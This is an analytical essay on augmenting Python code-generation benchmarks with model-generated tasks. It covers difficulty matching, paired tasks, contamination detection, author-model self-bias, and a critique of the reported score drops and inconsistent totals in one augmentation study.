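Discarding tasks by pass rate can defeat the purpose of adding them. Suppose a group of models passes 90% of HumanEval, and a designer keeps only threading tasks that they also pass about 90% of the time. The models' average score will barely change even if they are weak at threading, because the remaining tasks will then be ones that hardly test it, such as starting one thread and waiting for it to finish.

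Some of a task's difficulty comes from the concept it tests, and some comes from how the task is written. In concurrency, for example, if two threads each carry out three steps, the steps can happen in 20 different orders, and a correct program has to work in all of them. Removing that problem makes a task easier but also removes much of what makes concurrency worth testing. Eight sub-goals or an awkward output format would make a task on any concept harder. "Without changing difficulty" can sensibly mean keeping the difficulty that comes from how tasks are written constant, while letting the difficulty that comes from the concept vary.

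A designer can match new and old tasks on features that don't depend on models' results, such as description length, number of requirements, number of branches in the solution and strictness of the tests. This avoids excluding a task just because models are bad at its concept. These features are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a three-line recursive function can be harder to write than 30 lines of input checking.

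Another test is to compare models with human programmers. If skilled Python programmers do equally well on the threading tasks and the original ones, but models do much worse on threading, the models probably have a specific weakness there. If both groups do worse on threading by a similar amount, the concept is probably hard for everyone.

### Pairs of matched tasks

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to write tasks in pairs that differ only in whether they require the concept. A pair for file handling might look like this:

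- Without files: `count_errors(logs)` receives a dictionary of file names and their text, and returns the number of lines that start with "ERROR".
- With files: `count_errors(folder)` receives the path of a folder and returns the same number for the text files in it.

Both versions have the same counting and expected outputs, and their descriptions are about equally long. The tests for the second version create a real folder, so a solution has to read files. The second description must specify details such as the text encoding and whether to search subfolders, because otherwise that version would also be vaguer than the first. With those details specified, a lower pass rate on the second version is good evidence that file handling is the cause.

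Pairs for other concepts can use the behavioural tests described earlier. For concurrency, both versions could require the results of ten slow requests, with a one-second time limit in only one. Closures and decorators are harder to pair, because a program's behaviour rarely shows whether it uses them.

C³-Bench, from *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), is a partial precedent. Its 2,195 Python tasks draw on HumanEval and SAFIM. The researchers took segments from the middle of existing solutions and developed several equivalent implementations of each, with instructions for producing them. The problem therefore stays the same while the required code changes. C³-Bench measures whether models follow these instructions, but a designer could use the same method to compare versions of a problem with and without a given concept.

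Logits are better than percentage points for comparing pass rates, because a concept with the same effect can produce different percentage-point drops on easy and harder pairs. If a concept lowers a model's pass rate by 0.81 logits, the rate falls from 90% to 80% on easy pairs, a drop of 10 points, and from 70% to 51% on harder ones, a drop of 19. The pairs also mustn't be too easy, because if a model passes every version of every task, its results won't show whether one version is harder for it.

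To analyse many models together, researchers can add one term to the IRT formula. For the version of task i that requires the concept, the log-odds that model j passes are

θⱼ − bᵢ − δⱼ

where δⱼ is the cost of the concept for that model. The version without the concept leaves out δⱼ. Results on that version determine θⱼ − bᵢ, so researchers can now estimate the cost separately, which they couldn't do from the new tasks alone.

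Suppose two models both pass 73% of the tasks without the concept. If requiring the concept lowers the log-odds of passing by 0.2 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, they pass 69% and 38% of the versions that require it. Their equal scores on the original benchmark would hide this large difference. If it lowers the log-odds by 0.85 for each model, both pass 54%, so the new tasks lower their scores without showing a difference between them. Testing many models shows which case is typical.

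A large average drop in performance could mean either that models lack knowledge of the concept or that they know it but find it hard to apply. To distinguish these, a third version of each task could include a short guide to the concept. Liu and colleagues used a similar control for APIs. They gave the model information that included explanations of how an API works, drawn from papers, source code or documentation. If a guide to Python's file functions removed most of the drop on file-handling tasks, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. A guide might help less with threads, because a programmer can know every function in the `threading` module and still overlook one of the orders in which the threads' steps can run.

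The main drawback is that this design needs many tasks. With 40 pairs and one attempt at each version, a difference between pass rates of 80% and 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the results within each pair are unrelated. With 400 pairs, it is about 3 points. The error is somewhat smaller with repeated attempts, or if a model tends to pass or fail both versions of a pair. Adding models has limited benefit because they often fail the same tasks. A set of 440 tasks, as in the KU study, would provide 220 pairs, or only 20 for each of the eleven KUs. Researchers would learn more from a study of that size if it covered only one or two concepts.

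## Contamination and bias toward the model that wrote the tasks

A new task on threads measures skill with threads only if a model has to work out the answer. A model that saw the task, or a close equivalent, during training may pass from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination can distort a comparison between an original and an augmented benchmark in either direction. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so contamination has probably raised scores on them. If the added tasks are fresh, part of the drop on the augmented benchmark comes from losing that advantage rather than from the new concepts. If the added tasks are also contaminated, they look easier than they are and can hide a model's weakness.

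Generated tasks may be easier for the model that wrote them than for other models, in which case its score isn't comparable with theirs.

### How a new task can turn out to be old

The code a task was generated from may already be in a model's training data. The KU study's files come from popular GitHub projects, the kind of code that model developers collect. The researchers copied the files in November 2024, but most of the code is probably older. Prior exposure helps a model more when the task keeps more of the original file, and CodeBenchGen's adapted functions keep far more than the KU task of doubling a list of numbers.

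A task may also restate one from another benchmark or an exercise site. The published KU task on exceptions, which requires turning the text `4, x, 7` into the list `[4, 7]`, could come from almost any beginner's course. If the original task is in the benchmark that the designer is augmenting, the same problem also counts twice in the score.

When asked for a task on generators, the author model may reword a problem from its training data without anyone noticing. That problem is probably also in the training data of evaluated models that learned from the same public sources. None of the four automatic checks in the KU pipeline compares a draft with existing problems.

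Finally, tasks leak after publication as people copy them into repositories, tutorials and datasets for training other models. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it if they repeatedly choose the model version that scores best. According to Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, Matton and colleagues documented direct leakage, transfer through synthetic data and this kind of selection in 2024. Matton's group also released LBPP, a set of Python problems meant to be free of contamination. Models scored noticeably lower on LBPP than on older benchmarks, but it was also deliberately harder, so the drop doesn't show how much contamination had inflated the older scores.

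Each route calls for a different check:

| Why the task isn't new | What can detect it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Its source code was in training data | Searching the training data, or using only code newer than the model | Training data that developers keep secret, and old functions copied into new files |
| It restates an existing task | Text overlap or semantic matching with known tasks | Reworded tasks (text overlap), and sources that nobody searched (both) |
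| The author model reproduced a problem | Semantic matching with a large open collection of training data | Originals outside that collection |
| It leaked after publication | Comparing results on public tasks with results on a private set | Leaks that help equally on both sets |

Release dates are a good defence against contamination for problems that people write for a new programming contest, because a model whose training ended earlier can't have seen those exact problems. They are much less useful for generated tasks, because a task that a language model writes today about flattening a nested list will be new only in its wording.

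### Text overlap and semantic matching

The standard way to remove test tasks from training data is to look for shared text. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 matching words, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. These filters catch copies, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a case they miss. An MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. A training example does the same job with a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two share very little text, but a model that has learned one can solve the other.

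Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the equivalents they had found in training data. The GPT-3 method removed 0.10% of the MBPP pairs, and the GPT-4 method removed 0.27%. All the methods combined removed 0.57% of the pairs for MBPP and 10.87% for CodeForces, a set of contest problems. Finding no overlap with a text filter therefore rules out little more than copying.

Semantic matching compares what tasks ask for. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, sort pairs of tasks into four categories. Suppose a benchmark task is to double every number in a list and add up the results with a thread pool. A training task could relate to it in these ways:

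- Functionally identical: the same request in other words.
- Nearly identical: the same problem with a small change, such as also returning the length of the list.
- Shared logic: a different goal that needs the same method, such as squaring the numbers in a thread pool and returning the largest.
- Unrelated: reversing a string.

TRACER first uses a language model to rewrite both task descriptions in one format, with separate entries for the goal, input, output and constraints. It then scores how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. It labels pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 as identical and those at 0.6 or below as unrelated, and a language model categorizes the pairs in between. Lastly, it drops any pair that includes a trivial task, such as computing an average, because such tasks are very common.

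Di and colleagues tested it on 540 hand-labelled pairs that matched tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with three public training sets. With the first three categories counted as contamination, they measured performance with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged pairs that are really contaminated and R is the share of contaminated pairs that the system flags. TRACER had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.57 for text matching, 0.65 for a method that also compares programs, and 0.29 for an earlier method that asks a language model for a yes or no. That earlier method never raised a false alarm but found only 17% of the contaminated pairs.

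The test probably overstates somewhat how well TRACER works. All 540 pairs already had a similarity above 0.5, so the test excluded equivalent tasks with very different descriptions. Removing the filter for trivial tasks lowered the F1 for the four-way labels from 0.91 to 0.74, which suggests that the human labels follow the same rule about trivial tasks. That rule is questionable for an augmented benchmark. The doubling task might well count as trivial, and TRACER would then leave it out of the report however often it appears in training data. TRACER also compares only descriptions, so it can miss a task whose solution appears in the training data under an unrelated description.

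The "shared logic" category should also be applied carefully. A designer who adds tasks on threads wants to know whether models have learned to use threads, and models can only learn this from examples that share the logic. If all such examples counted as contamination, there would be nothing left to measure. The first two categories are much better grounds for rejecting a generated task.

Comparing each of the 440 KU tasks with its 100 closest matches in an open collection would be affordable, at roughly $420. This estimate is based on an earlier check of 13,489 pairs with GPT-5, which cost $128.60, or about a cent per pair. A match would show that the task isn't new, but not whether a particular closed model had trained on it. Finding no match would be weak evidence against contamination, since the large commercial developers don't publish their training data.

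### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues call training on semantic equivalents of test tasks "soft contamination". They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data, and searched all the data from the later stages of its training and a random 1% of the earlier data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test task, they found text close to it in meaning and used a Gemini model to identify the equivalents. An equivalent could pose the same problem as the test task, pose a more general one, or supply the idea needed to solve the test task. They then rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger Gemini model.

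Every MBPP task and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems were judged to have at least one equivalent. The MBPP finding looks reliable, because about 40% of the sampled close matches were equivalents. The CodeForces figure depends more on the judges' accuracy. With 100 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give 63% of problems at least one false match. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a hand-labelled sample, so the figure depends heavily on the second judge. The first judge also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other, and such misses would make the true figure higher.

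The next question was whether such equivalents raise scores. The researchers split MBPP in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the tasks in one half, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training examples | Half used for training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
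| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar tasks that aren't equivalents | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Copies mostly helped with the copied tasks, but equivalents helped about as much with tasks that had no equivalent in the training set as with tasks that had one. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other half could be partly due to chance. The 12-point gain on HumanEval is somewhat more reliable.

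On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, the same kind of training added about 20 points on both halves but nothing on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model improves at one benchmark without improving at the skill. The lack of improvement on the puzzles is weaker evidence than it seems, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on them to begin with. The code result doesn't fit this pattern, because HumanEval improved more than MBPP. Perhaps the equivalents taught the model to write short Python functions, which is the skill both benchmarks are supposed to measure. Or perhaps the two sets of basic exercises overlap so much that an equivalent of an MBPP task is often close to a HumanEval task too. Nobody has tested whether such training would also raise scores on tasks about threads or files.

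A last experiment used a more realistic number of equivalents. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were equivalents, which works out to about four per task in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers therefore took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four equivalents for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. MuSR equivalents also made up 5% of the training set, far more than one benchmark's equivalents would in ordinary training data. The experiment shows that a few equivalents per question are enough to raise scores, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from an MBPP score.

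Even exact copies of test problems can get into training data. Olmo 3's developers reported results on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, when the model's training data included at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test set. They have since corrected this. The overlap was found because they publish their data, and similar mistakes would be much harder to find in models whose data is not public.

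### Training tasks that resemble test tasks

Developers now generate large numbers of coding tasks to train their models. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a method that closely resembles those used to generate benchmarks. IQuest's own model builds working environments from GitHub repositories. The tasks draw on bug reports, code changes, documentation and patterns in logs of how people use the company's tools. Agents write some of the tests. A reference solution must pass them and an empty answer must fail, and an agent repairs tasks whose parts are inconsistent. The system adds constraints to tasks the model solves too easily, and keeps valid tasks that expose the model's failures. For an earlier stage of training, the company built more than a million runnable tasks from repositories.

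The KU pipeline follows much the same steps as IQuest's, but it produces short functions, while most of IQuest's tasks involve work in a whole software environment. A benchmark such as BenchMeUp's could have tasks much closer to IQuest's. Two pipelines that start from the same popular repositories could also pick the same bug or function. One company's report can't show how common this practice is, although other developers have the same reasons to adopt it.

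Spiesberger and colleagues didn't cover the latest synthetic data from this kind of training environment, and Olmo 3's data contains relatively few deliberate rewordings. Both are reasons to expect more soft contamination in commercial models than the researchers found. They also take seriously the objection that this contamination may not matter, since a model trained on every common kind of programming task may be useful for all of them. A high score on generated thread tasks would then be a fair guide to similar work, but a poor guide to thread problems unlike those in training. To distinguish skill at familiar problems from skill at unfamiliar ones, a designer would need some tasks that no pipeline of this sort is likely to produce, such as ones that programmers write about unusual bugs.

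### Measuring an author model's advantage

Even with no contamination, a model may do better on tasks it wrote itself. Comparing raw scores can't show this, because one model's tasks may simply be easier than another's. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They calculate

self-bias = (relative score on its own benchmark) − (relative score on a human-made benchmark)

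Suppose an author model scores 60% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.2. On a human-made benchmark, it scores 66% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.1. The difference, 0.1, is its self-bias.

Seven models each wrote questions in mathematics and in language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 50%, these values correspond to about 5 and 3 percentage points.

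To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one factor at a time. To test the effect of style, they had the model reword human-written questions and kept the answer key the same. To test the effect of subject matter, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators, reword and answer the model's own questions. To test the effect of errors in the key, they used human-written questions but marked responses against the model's answers.

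| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Measured directly, all together | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Errors in the answer key are the largest part, at 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the marking then counts it as correct.

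The remedy is to have several models write the tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and correct their answer keys after seeing each other's answers. These steps lowered the self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100 in the main experiment. Combining the models' questions into one benchmark lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest lowered it to 0.014. Most of the improvement looks like dilution, since a model that wrote a fifth of the questions gains only about a fifth as much in its overall score from any advantage on them. A designer could get most of the benefit just by dividing the work among five unrelated models.

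### Writing the tests and judging the answers

Some benchmarks also use a language model as the judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study by a mostly Google team, separated the roles of task writer and judge in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three translated them. The researchers ranked the translations of each text from 1 (best) to 3. They defined self-bias as a model's average rank under its own benchmark minus its average rank under the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. For example, a model with an average rank of 1.2 under its own benchmark and 1.5 under the others has a self-bias of −0.3.

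To isolate the bias that comes from writing the tests, the researchers scored the translations with a separate metric. For translations from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara or Luo into English, the self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, the self-bias grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55 respectively, and every model ranked itself first.

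The judging role alone also produced bias on texts written by people. For translation into English, this bias was −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30, larger for each model than the bias from writing tests. The two biases are not additive, since GPT's bias from judging alone is larger than its bias from both roles together.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias that comes from a model writing the texts itself to repetition. In languages that the models know poorly, each one repeats its own stock phrases, which it then translates better than the other models do. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. Keeping the 50 most varied of every 200 texts, instead of a random 50, reduced the bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT, and eliminated it for Claude. When the models wrote in English, the bias mostly disappeared. They found a similar pattern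 with chatbot questions, where self-bias in English was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but still −0.21 for GPT.

### How far this carries over to code

Neither study tested programming. Yuan and colleagues covered mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, and Xu and colleagues covered translation and open-ended chat. Code benchmarks mark answers by running tests, which removes the largest source of bias in the translation study, the use of a model to judge answers. The separate metric in that study played a similar role to running tests, so the smaller figures for bias from having a model write the test set are more relevant to code. Most programming tasks also have English descriptions, and Xu and colleagues found the least bias for English.

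Wrong answer keys do carry over to code benchmarks, where the key consists of the expected outputs in the tests. In the earlier example of counting days, the author model passes if it repeats its mistake when tested, while a model that counts correctly fails. Suppose 10% of tasks have such an error. If the author model repeats its mistake on half of them and other models make it on a tenth, the author model gains about 4 percentage points on the others. Independently checking every reference solution would remove this advantage along with the faulty tasks.

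The model that judges generated tasks can also bias a benchmark. GPT-4o judged which of GPT-4o-mini's drafts matched their descriptions, so tasks whose descriptions OpenAI's models interpret unusually may have been more likely to be kept. Rare concepts might also be prone to bias. If a model can produce only one or two uses of a context manager, its tasks on that subject will be repetitive and will favor its own way of coding. This is a guess by analogy with rare languages, but it is a reason to check each concept separately for bias.

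### GPT-4o-mini on its own tasks

GPT-4o-mini wrote all 440 KU tasks and was also one of the seven models tested on them. It passed 46% at pass@1, while the other six ranged from 16% to 59%. It had the highest score on HumanEval but only the fourth highest on its own tasks. Its pass@5 was 55%, so it often failed five times in a row on tasks it had already solved when writing them. This may be because it wrote each solution and its tests together, so both could rely on details that the description leaves out.

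This looks like good evidence against bias, and Yuan and colleagues' formula seems to support this. The seven models averaged 68% on HumanEval and 40% on the new tasks, and GPT-4o-mini's relative score fell from 1.30 to 1.15, a self-bias of −0.15. Without GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose zero on generators may have come from a technical fault, the self-bias is about −0.25.

But the formula assumes that both benchmarks test the same abilities. Yuan and colleagues compared generated mathematics questions with human-written ones, whereas the KU tasks deliberately cover concepts that HumanEval lacks, and GPT-4o-mini may be worse at those than its rivals. Its 46% includes an advantage of 6 points if it would have passed 40% of equally hard tasks by a neutral author, but reflects a disadvantage if it would have passed 50%, and the published scores fit either case. Contamination of HumanEval could also make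 the bias estimate misleading. Yuan and colleagues found that some models had negative bias on every generated benchmark, and traced this to contamination that had inflated their scores on the human-made one. A top score for GPT-4o-mini would not show favouritism either, since a strong model can come first on its own tasks without it.

Having a second model write tasks too would settle the question much better. Both models would work from the same files and KUs, and each would attempt both sets of tasks. Suppose model A passes 60% of its own tasks and 50% of B's, while B passes 50% of A's tasks and 55% of its own. A is then 10 points ahead on its own tasks and 5 points behind on B's. The 15-point difference between these gaps is the sum of the two models' advantages on their own tasks. Differences in general ability cancel out, and so does any difference in difficulty that affects both models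 equally. With 220 tasks from each model, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues could have done this without enlarging the benchmark.

### Publishing tasks or keeping them unseen

Independent readers can find faulty tasks only if they can read them. The mistakes in three KU examples are visible because the paper prints those examples, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered the public tasks. But publication also gives the next generation of models a chance to learn the tasks.

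*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of the usual ways of limiting contamination. A trusted organisation can keep the tasks private and run the tests itself, but others then can't easily verify the results. Designers can keep replacing the tasks, but that takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare scores over time. Private sets do reveal inflated scores. On a private counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the accuracy of some popular models fell by up to 13%.

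Their own proposal is to publish tasks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token at every layer. It can then start its answer from these and one further list of numbers, without the text. A designer would publish these numbers for one widely used model instead of the prompt text, and developers of other models would translate them for their own. The expected answers would stay in plain text.

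This protection suits code poorly because the tests would have to be public, and a test that calls `count_errors(folder)` and expects 3 reveals much of the task. It also looks weak. In a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, the first layer's stored values depend only on the token at each position. Anyone with the model's weights could calculate them for every token in its vocabulary and look up the matches. Even if the protection worked, human reviewers couldn't read the tasks to find faults.

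A designer could instead publish half the tasks on each concept and withhold the other half. If later models improve much more on the public half, those tasks have probably leaked. With 220 tasks in each half, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large leak. In the MBPP experiment, training on exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other, a gap that the comparison would probably reveal. But training on equivalents raised them by 8.7 and 7.2 points, so the two halves would still look almost the same.

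Generating tasks takes less work than writing them by hand, so replacing a benchmark's tasks is more practical when they are generated. A designer could keep each set of tasks private until a new set replaces it, then publish the old set and use some of its tasks as anchors to compare the two. Reviewers would then see every task, but only after people had relied on the scores.

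## What a score on an augmented benchmark shows

All seven models that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues tested scored lower on the augmented benchmarks than on HumanEval and MBPP, and the researchers concluded that the original benchmarks had overestimated the models' ability. Two of the models came from OpenAI. The other five were open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 3 and IBM's Granite 3. The first three columns are pass@1 scores, and the last two give the relative drop, which is the fall in score divided by the original score:

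| Model | HumanEval | New tasks | Augmented HumanEval | Drop from HumanEval (%) | Drop from MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 16.07 | 6.07 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 16.93 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 18.84 | 4.02 |
| Granite 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 19.13 | 5.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 29.69 | 7.67 |
| Mixtral | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 36.44 | 12.23 |
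| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 44.82 | 15.61 |

Across pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5, the drop in scores ranged from 12.54% to 44.82% on HumanEval, but only from 4.02% to 15.61% on MBPP. More attempts didn't help much on the new tasks. Llama 3's score on them rose from 0.52 with one attempt to 0.60 with five, so it failed mostly the same tasks every time.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. But the problems in interpreting the scores would be the same for any model.

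### Same tasks, different drops

The researchers added the same 440 tasks to both benchmarks, yet the drops on MBPP were only about a fifth to a third as large. Most of the difference is arithmetic. If a benchmark has n old tasks and m new ones,

augmented score = (n × old score + m × new score) / (n + m)

relative drop = m/(n + m) × (1 − new score / old score)

The fraction m/(n + m) is the new tasks' share of the benchmark. It is 73% for HumanEval (440 of 604) and 31% for MBPP (440 of 1,414), because MBPP has far more old tasks. The rest of the formula depends on the model, which usually starts with a lower score on MBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.46 on the new tasks is 48% below its HumanEval score of 0.89, but 36% below its MBPP score of 0.72.

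By choosing how many new tasks to add, the designer can make the drop anything from almost zero to almost the full gap between a model's scores on the old and new tasks. The KU pipeline produced 55 tasks per round. After one round, GPT-4o-mini's score on augmented HumanEval would have been about 0.78, a drop of 12%. After eight rounds, it would be 0.58, a drop of 35%. With ten times as many new tasks as old ones, it would be 0.50, a drop of 44%. The stopping rule determined the number of rounds in this study, so a different rule would have changed the reported drop.

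Adding tasks can also change how the models rank. GPT-4o-mini leads on HumanEval, but Gemma 3 would overtake it after about 115 new tasks, and Llama 3 would after about 410.

### Totals that don't match

All seven pass@1 totals that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues report for augmented HumanEval are about 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the formula gives. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89 on 164 tasks and 0.46 on the other 440, which averages 0.58 over all 604 tasks, but the reported total is 0.63. Rounding could explain at most 1 point of each difference.

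The totals would make sense if the test had used about 260 new tasks instead of 440, though the estimate ranges from about 240 to 285 depending on the model. The MBPP totals also fit a smaller number, about 260 to 300.

The scores on the new tasks also differ between the two comparisons, although the tasks should be identical. Gemma 3 scored 0.59 on them in the HumanEval comparison and 0.53 in the MBPP one, and Granite 3 scored 0.47 and 0.41. Both gaps are 6 points, but two runs on 440 tasks should rarely differ by more than 3, because pass@5 requires at least five answers per task. Perhaps each comparison used a different subset of the tasks, but the paper doesn't explain either discrepancy.

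If the scores on the old and new tasks are right and there are 440 new tasks, the true drops on HumanEval are larger than the published ones. At pass@1, they would range from about 19% to 55% instead of 16% to 45%. The error therefore doesn't favour the researchers' conclusion, but it makes the exact percentages unreliable. It also affects the ranking, because GPT-4o-mini leads Llama 3 by 3 points in the published totals but is practically tied with it in the corrected ones.

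Another reason to doubt the top of the range is that it comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored zero on closures, exception handling, generators and networking. A technical fault could explain such scores, as suggested above for generators. Without that model, the largest published drop is Mixtral's 37.44% at pass@3.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues also report that the drops are statistically significant in a Wilcoxon test on the seven pairs of scores. When all seven scores fall, this test gives a p-value of about 0.016, however small the falls are. The result supports the claim that similar models would also score lower on these tasks, but it provides no evidence about why.

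### Did HumanEval overestimate the models?

The drop shows an overestimate only if people read a HumanEval score as a measure of general Python programming, not just of writing standalone functions. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues can reply that developers and researchers rely on HumanEval and MBPP as primary tests of code generation, whatever the benchmarks' creators intended. This is reasonable, but it means the overestimate comes from how people interpret the score, which a better description of the benchmark could also correct.

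The augmented benchmark also has to be closer to general programming than the original. Its mix of KU instances is closer, but the score counts tasks. The new tasks make up 73% of augmented HumanEval, while their eleven KUs make up only about 17% of instances in the real projects. By that measure, the original benchmark gave these concepts almost no weight, and the augmented one gives them more than four times their share in real projects.

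The best argument for the 73% weight is that instance counts understate how much code depends on these concepts. A file may contain hundreds of operators and only one class, but a programmer still has to know how to write that class to write the file. The researchers could check this with data they already have, by counting how many of the 7,573 project files use at least one of the eleven KUs. If most do, the weight might be defensible.

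A further assumption is that low scores on the new tasks reflect a lack of skill. Some tasks may have faulty tests, and many can be solved without the intended concept. The second problem actually helps the researchers' case, since a shortcut makes a task easier to pass and can't explain why models fail. Faulty tests are a more serious objection. Suppose some of the new tasks are impossible to pass, and each model does as well on the rest as on HumanEval. These are the shares of impossible tasks that would fully explain each model's score:

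| Model | Impossible tasks needed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 26 |
| StarCoder2 | 27 |
| Llama 3 | 30 |
| Granite 3 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 |
| Mixtral | 59 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75 |

A fault rate of about 30% could explain most of the drop for four of the seven models. That rate is high, but similar to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. Faults of this kind can't explain the other three models' scores, because Gemma 3's pass@5 of 0.64 implies that no more than about 36% of the tasks are impossible. So the valid new tasks were probably harder than HumanEval for GPT-4o-mini, at least.

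Even then, the cause could be that the new tasks are harder in general, since the prompt asked for medium to hard ones. But Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used the same prompt for every KU, and Gemma 3 still scored 0.88 on serialization and 0.32 on file handling. A general rise in difficulty wouldn't produce such a large gap. This is their best evidence that concepts matter, although nobody checked that the tasks on different KUs were equally hard.

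A control group would have been a simple way to test whether the missing concepts caused GPT-4o-mini's drop. The same pipeline could write 40 tasks on loops and 40 on string manipulation, both of which HumanEval already covers. If GPT-4o-mini also scored about 0.46 on those, the missing concepts wouldn't be the reason for its drop. If it scored 0.85, they would be a much more plausible explanation.

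The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Every model scored lower on the new tasks than on either original benchmark, so adding them to either benchmark lowers the model's average. This supports the conclusion that a high HumanEval score doesn't guarantee a high score on these 440 tasks. Claiming that HumanEval overestimated a model by 30% would also require justifying the weight given to the new tasks and showing that they are valid and no harder for reasons unrelated to the concepts they test.

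Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues go further and suggest that models find these KUs difficult "likely because current benchmarks give limited attention" to them. But their own results suggest that absence from HumanEval and MBPP is probably not the main cause. Generators, closures and serialization are absent from both benchmarks, yet five of the seven models scored at least 0.65 on all three. Exception handling, the only one of the eleven KUs that occurs in either benchmark, had the lowest average score.

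### Scores for individual concepts

These are the pass@1 scores by KU for the five models that did best on the new tasks:

| Knowledge unit | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini | Granite 3 | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Serialization | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Closures | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Decorators | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
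| Concurrency | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Context managers | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Databases | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Object-oriented programming | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Networking | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Exception handling | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| File handling | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

No model scored highest on every concept. StarCoder2 had the highest score on databases and the lowest of these five on networking. GPT-4o-mini led on concurrency but had the lowest score of the five on files. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did badly overall, had the highest score of all seven models on decorators, at 0.71.

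Every model in the table did better on concurrency than on exception handling, which is surprising because concurrency is much harder for people. Python courses usually cover exception handling soon after the basics, and the published task on it is a beginner's exercise. Most of the concurrency tasks may be like the published one, which gives the design and has a one-line shortcut, while the exception-handling tasks may have stricter or faulty tests. The score of 0.20 on exception handling applies to those particular tasks, and other tasks on the same concept could give a very different score.

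It is also imprecise. With a pass rate p on n tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

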